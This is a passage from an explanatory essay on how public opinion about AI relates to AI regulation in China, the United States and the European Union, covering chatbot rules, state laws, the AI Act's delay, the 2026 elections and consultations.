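Chinese respondents were less worried than any of the other publics about losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions. They also had the most confidence in international rules, and agreed more strongly than Americans that such rules help secure peace (5.81 against 5.38). Both answers are in line with their government's position, so they may partly reflect what people have learned to say.

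There is less evidence that people in China want to slow AI down. In the 2024 survey of students at two leading universities, 35% supported a pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, well below the share of American adults who had supported one a year earlier. Present evidence suggests that many Chinese respondents want rules, such as labels on AI products and human control over weapons, but don't want progress to stop.

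## Have public attitudes shaped AI regulation?

Public worry does not seem to be the main reason governments regulate AI, since China has stricter national rules than the United States but a less worried public. In the Melbourne study, as Wang points out, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, while the US Congress had not passed a general AI law by late 2026. The European Union (EU), where many people have no firm opinion of AI, has the most comprehensive law of the three.

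Public opinion may have had some influence. American towns and states have passed rules that Congress has not. In China, where AI is popular, officials may regulate it to maintain public support.

### Three sets of rules

The table gives the main steps. For China, it shows the year in which each set of rules took effect.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | – | – | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
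| **2022** | Recommendation algorithms | – | – |
| **2023** | Deepfakes; generative AI | President Biden orders developers to report safety tests | – |
| **2024** | – | Colorado passes a broad law on AI discrimination | The AI Act enters into force |
| **2025** | Labels on AI content | President Trump revokes Biden's order; California and New York regulate the largest developers | The first bans apply |
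| **2026** | Human-like chatbots | Illinois requires outside audits; Colorado narrows its law | An amendment delays the duties for high-risk systems |

Most of China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's internet regulator, which writes separate rules for each kind of product. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must register certain algorithms, label synthetic content, check users' identities and control their models' training data and output. The first two sets of rules were mainly about online content. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) explains that the required safety evaluations were meant to stop material that was politically sensitive or infringed people's economic or social rights.

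China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate a personality to provide ongoing emotional companionship, but not work assistants or customer service. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user seems addicted, the company must show reminders that the companion is a machine, and if a user seems to be planning suicide, it must alert a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users. The rules also protect the Party by forbidding content that promotes separatism or violates "socialist core values".

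China has no general AI law either. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that in March the legislature was still planning to research one. In May the cabinet promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). China therefore differs from the United States less in what its legislature has done than in how much its regulators can do without a general law.

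In the United States, much of the argument is about who may regulate AI. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that such an order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs lawsuits and funding conditions.

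In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Leading members of both parties also criticized the bill.

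Meanwhile, the states kept passing AI laws. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The Illinois law also requires yearly outside audits, which *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White) describes as the first of their kind. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 law, which would have made companies assess whether their systems discriminate, with a narrower one. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly requires companies to tell people when AI helps decide on a job or a loan, explain a refusal within 30 days and, where "commercially reasonable", have a person review it.

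The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models. It also sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. These requirements were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

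Which regime is strictest depends on the measure. The largest fine in China's chatbot rules is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Chinese authorities can order a chatbot service to stop, and few companies there would risk challenging them publicly.

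### The cultural account

The best-known comparison of the three regimes is *Digital Empires* (2023), by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. The book describes an American model driven by markets, a Chinese model driven by the state and a European model driven by individual rights. Others turn this into a claim about national character, saying that Europeans are cautious, Americans trust companies and the Chinese accept direction from above.

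Bradford's scheme describes the laws fairly well. Chinese rules cover both state security and consumer protection, the AI Act refers repeatedly to fundamental rights, and Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. But the scheme is a poor description of public opinion in the United States. More Americans expect federal AI rules to be too weak than too strong, and only about a quarter trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Congress has been much more willing to leave AI to the market than the public seems to be.

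Culture may well shape AI regulation through institutions, such as a constitution that strongly protects speech and a legal profession suspicious of regulators. If so, the explanation is a country's political history, and what people tell pollsters about AI matters much less.

Nor does European opinion match European law very closely. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, people in northern and western Europe were more hopeful about AI than Americans were. The more hopeful public got the stricter law. Europeans might want strict rules because they value rights rather than because they fear AI. But in the four-country study of ethical priorities, Germans did not differ significantly from the average on any principle, including privacy. (That study covers only one EU country, and its method may have missed modest differences.)

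Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with biotechnology, and argues that each public has its own habits for deciding which scientific claims to believe. Americans expect opposing sides to attack each other's evidence in the open, often in court. Germans look to expert bodies in which the main interests have seats, and Britons rely more on individuals with a record of public service.

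This fits American AI policy well. Parents have sued companies over chatbots they blame for their children's suicides, Pennsylvania has sued the operator of a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued Colorado. But the theory is better at explaining how a country argues about rules than how strict those rules are, because a lawsuit can make AI law stricter, as the parents hope, or weaker, as xAI hopes.

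*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, is the most direct test of the idea that Europe is more cautious than the United States. It compares how the two regulate many risks. Such comparisons usually rely on famous cases, such as genetically modified food, where Europe is clearly stricter. For a quantitative study, Wiener, James Hammitt and others instead listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged which side regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

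They found no significant difference on average across all the risks. Europe was stricter on hormones in beef, for example, while the United States was stricter on fine particles in the air and on blood donors who might carry mad cow disease. Europe became slightly more precautionary relative to the United States after about 1990, but their relative strictness didn't change for most risks.

These results are strong evidence against a general European preference for precaution. They don't show that Europe and the United States are equally cautious about AI, since the data end in 2004 and contain no comparable technology. But if caution depends on the risk, explaining the AI Act requires a reason for Europe to be cautious about AI in particular, and "European culture" doesn't provide one. The EU's caution also varied by risk in the 2026 amendment, which relaxed the timetable for hiring software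 but tightened the law on fake nudes.

### Parties, structure, money, courts and rivalry

Party control explains recent swings in US federal AI policy better than public opinion does. In 2023 a Democratic president ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and his Republican successor revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. Americans' nervousness about AI barely changed between the two orders.

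But party can't be the whole explanation, because Congress passed no general AI law under Biden either. Members' views also don't always divide by party. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

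The federal system helps explain why the states have done more. A controversial bill in Congress must pass the House, usually win 60 of 100 Senate votes, and avoid a presidential veto. State legislatures face fewer obstacles, and there are 50 of them, so a worried public can get some laws passed by succeeding in only a few states. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, even though Trump had told states to stop.

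Companies have influenced what these bills contain. Governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills that they thought were too hard on the industry, and legislators came back with narrower ones. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* finds that broad proposals like the EU's AI Act, already rare in the states, became even rarer in 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that lobbies for start-ups, suggests that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers. But these developers didn't get everything they wanted. Illinois's law includes outside audits, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes campaigners had failed to get into the earlier laws.

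Courts can weaken a law before anyone has enforced it, as the Colorado case shows. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the state's 2024 AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that companies could prevent unintended discrimination only by treating people differently by race and sex, which would violate the Constitution. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the only state law Trump's order had singled out.

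A court order then barred Colorado's attorney general from opening an investigation until two weeks after a ruling on a motion that xAI had not yet filed. According to Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup*, xAI didn't have to file it until four weeks after the attorney general had finished writing detailed rules. The order also covered any replacement law passed in that session. In May the governor signed the replacement, which dropped many of the challenged provisions. The lawsuit may only have sped up the law's replacement. Wilson (2026), in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*, describes a two-year dispute and a deadline for rewriting the law, and businesses had opposed it from the start.

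Economic rivalry pushes all three governments in the same direction. Trump says that a patchwork of state laws is too risky in a race with China. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and EU leaders worry about depending on both rivals. Because all three face this pressure, it does little to explain why their laws differ. It helps more to explain why, within the same year, the US government attacked state laws and the EU delayed its own, when neither public was asking for weaker rules.

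### How opinion could reach the law

Jungherr calls public opinion an "enabling condition" for regulation and says it can work through pressure on politicians, or because politicians share their society's hopes and doubts. In the second case, a country's laws would match public opinion even if politicians never looked at the polls. A match is therefore weak evidence that opinion influenced the law, and researchers need cases where they can trace the connection step by step.

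Public attitudes have shaped AI regulation most clearly where voters made the rules themselves. On 3 November 2026, American communities voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Nine of those 40 votes were on non-binding questions, and the other 31 directly decided a rule or a local plan. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four times to rezone residential land for industry.

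Public opinion undoubtedly caused the policy in these places, but they are not typical of the country. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, and people mostly organize such votes where many of their neighbours are already angry. The rules also concern buildings rather than AI. A town that bans data centres does not change what chatbots say to children, and the company can build somewhere else.

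Still, some of the opposition did seem to be about AI. People in focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used to collect more personal data (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between the votes in Democratic and Republican areas, which suggests that the results reflect more than party loyalty.

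**National elections.** It is harder to show that AI affected who won seats in Congress. Democrats took both chambers in November 2026, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when Newsweek published its count had booster scores. But if about 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 even if no voter cared about AI. Republicans also lost ground almost everywhere that year, including 262 seats in state legislatures by Bonatesta's early count, so almost any opinion common among Republicans would appear to have hurt their candidates.

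The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. Yet when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, the same voters ranked AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. People can want strict rules on AI but vote based on other issues, such as food prices, so politicians can please many people by regulating AI and lose few votes if they don't.

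Politicians may respond to what they think voters want, regardless of what decides the vote. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In a poll that October, 71% of Ohioans had supported a temporary ban on new data centres. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, though one of them still lost. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, attributed their shift to public anger but had not seen their private polls.

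Political spending by the AI industry did not reliably overcome this public mood. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by technology investors, launched with about $100 million in announced support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how such groups changed their tactics when they met hostility from voters of both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans these groups supported lost. The wider swing against Republicans could explain those losses, but the groups changed tactics before the election, which is better evidence that the industry took public opinion seriously.

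After the election, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked both candidates for a plan to regulate AI from their first day. In his letter, he called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, proposed a special committee on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied within days with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to act quickly.

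These are good examples of politicians citing public concern, but so far they have led only to letters, and no laws have passed. Hickenlooper said Democrats would probably hold at most 56 Senate seats. They would need Republican votes to reach 60, and even more to override a Trump veto of the bill.

Governments also consult the public directly. More than 1,200 people and organizations answered the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. About four in ten wanted a new legal framework, and only 3% thought existing law was sufficient. The Commission then proposed the AI Act, but it had already stated its preference for new rules on high-risk systems in the consultation paper, so the replies gave it support for an existing plan. Only about a third of the replies came from private individuals.

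China also consults on its AI rules. The regulator published draft chatbot rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a heated discussion among AI specialists and independent media. The final version followed in April. We would need to see the comments to know who influenced the regulator and on which points.

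More is known about the effects of an earlier consultation, on China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The first draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version requires them only to take effective steps to improve the data, which is much easier. The change helped developers, and nothing suggests that ordinary users had asked for it. Sheehan explains that Chinese officials consult academics more than company leaders, and that academics sit on most of the government's advisory bodies. The people outside government who influence Chinese AI policy are therefore mostly experts.

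A government that faces no competitive elections may still watch for public complaints because it fears they could turn into protests. The best example is from China, where the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery companies in September 2020. The companies' algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights to avoid penalties, and readers were outraged. China's 2022 algorithm rules, which are otherwise mainly about online content, require platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

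The sequence of events suggests that public anger probably influenced the state, but this is not certain because the state was already campaigning against large technology companies. Public pressure also has limits. Readers could voice anger about delivery times because the target was a company, but public criticism of the state's own technology has had very different results. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police were seen questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the next year the city confined the festivities to designated places.

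China's chatbot rules may be another case. Officials say they want to promote the industry's healthy development, protect national security and defend citizens' rights, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, links the rules to concern about emotional dependence among children and old people. Parents probably share that concern, but so does the state, which worries about a shrinking population and may not want young people to prefer virtual partners. Wang argues that the authorities handle such problems from the top down and don't let anyone pressure them. If so, Chinese officials may act on public opinion, but the public can't force them to.

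### Does regulation change trust?

Regulation could also shape public attitudes. People might trust AI more if they know that someone is checking it, as passengers trust aircraft they can't inspect themselves. Some Chinese parents bought AI toys because they assumed the government would forbid dangerous ones. Similarly, Americans might be nervous partly because nobody seems to be in charge. Mamo, who advised campaigns in several states, found that voters were angrier about a world "less and less in their control" than about any one use of AI.

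Regulation can't have created the gap in public opinion between China and the United States, because the gap already existed in 2019, three years before the first Chinese rules on algorithms took effect. At most, later rules may have helped keep Chinese opinion favourable.

Comparing Germany, which the AI Act covers, with Britain, which it doesn't, gives a rough test of whether the Act raised trust in AI. Between Edelman's polls of November 2023 and October 2025, during which time the Act entered into force, trust rose more in Britain than in Germany. If the Act raised German trust, something else must have raised British trust even more. The comparison could miss a small effect, since most of the Act's duties didn't yet apply and many Germans had probably never heard of it. The delay to the Act's high-risk duties is also a poor explanation for the sharp fall in Germans' belief in AI's benefits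 in spring 2026, because the delay became law only that July.

Americans' confidence in AI regulation seems to depend more on which party is in power than on the rules themselves. After Trump returned to office, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained some, although Congress had passed no general AI law under Biden or Trump. A strict federal law might therefore reassure only supporters of the party that passed it.

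Rules that require disclosure of AI use may even reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for work. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it. Large majorities in China and the United States want companies to disclose their use of AI, and China already requires labels on AI content. If the result also applies to companies, disclosure will give people information they want but make them more suspicious of the companies that provide it.
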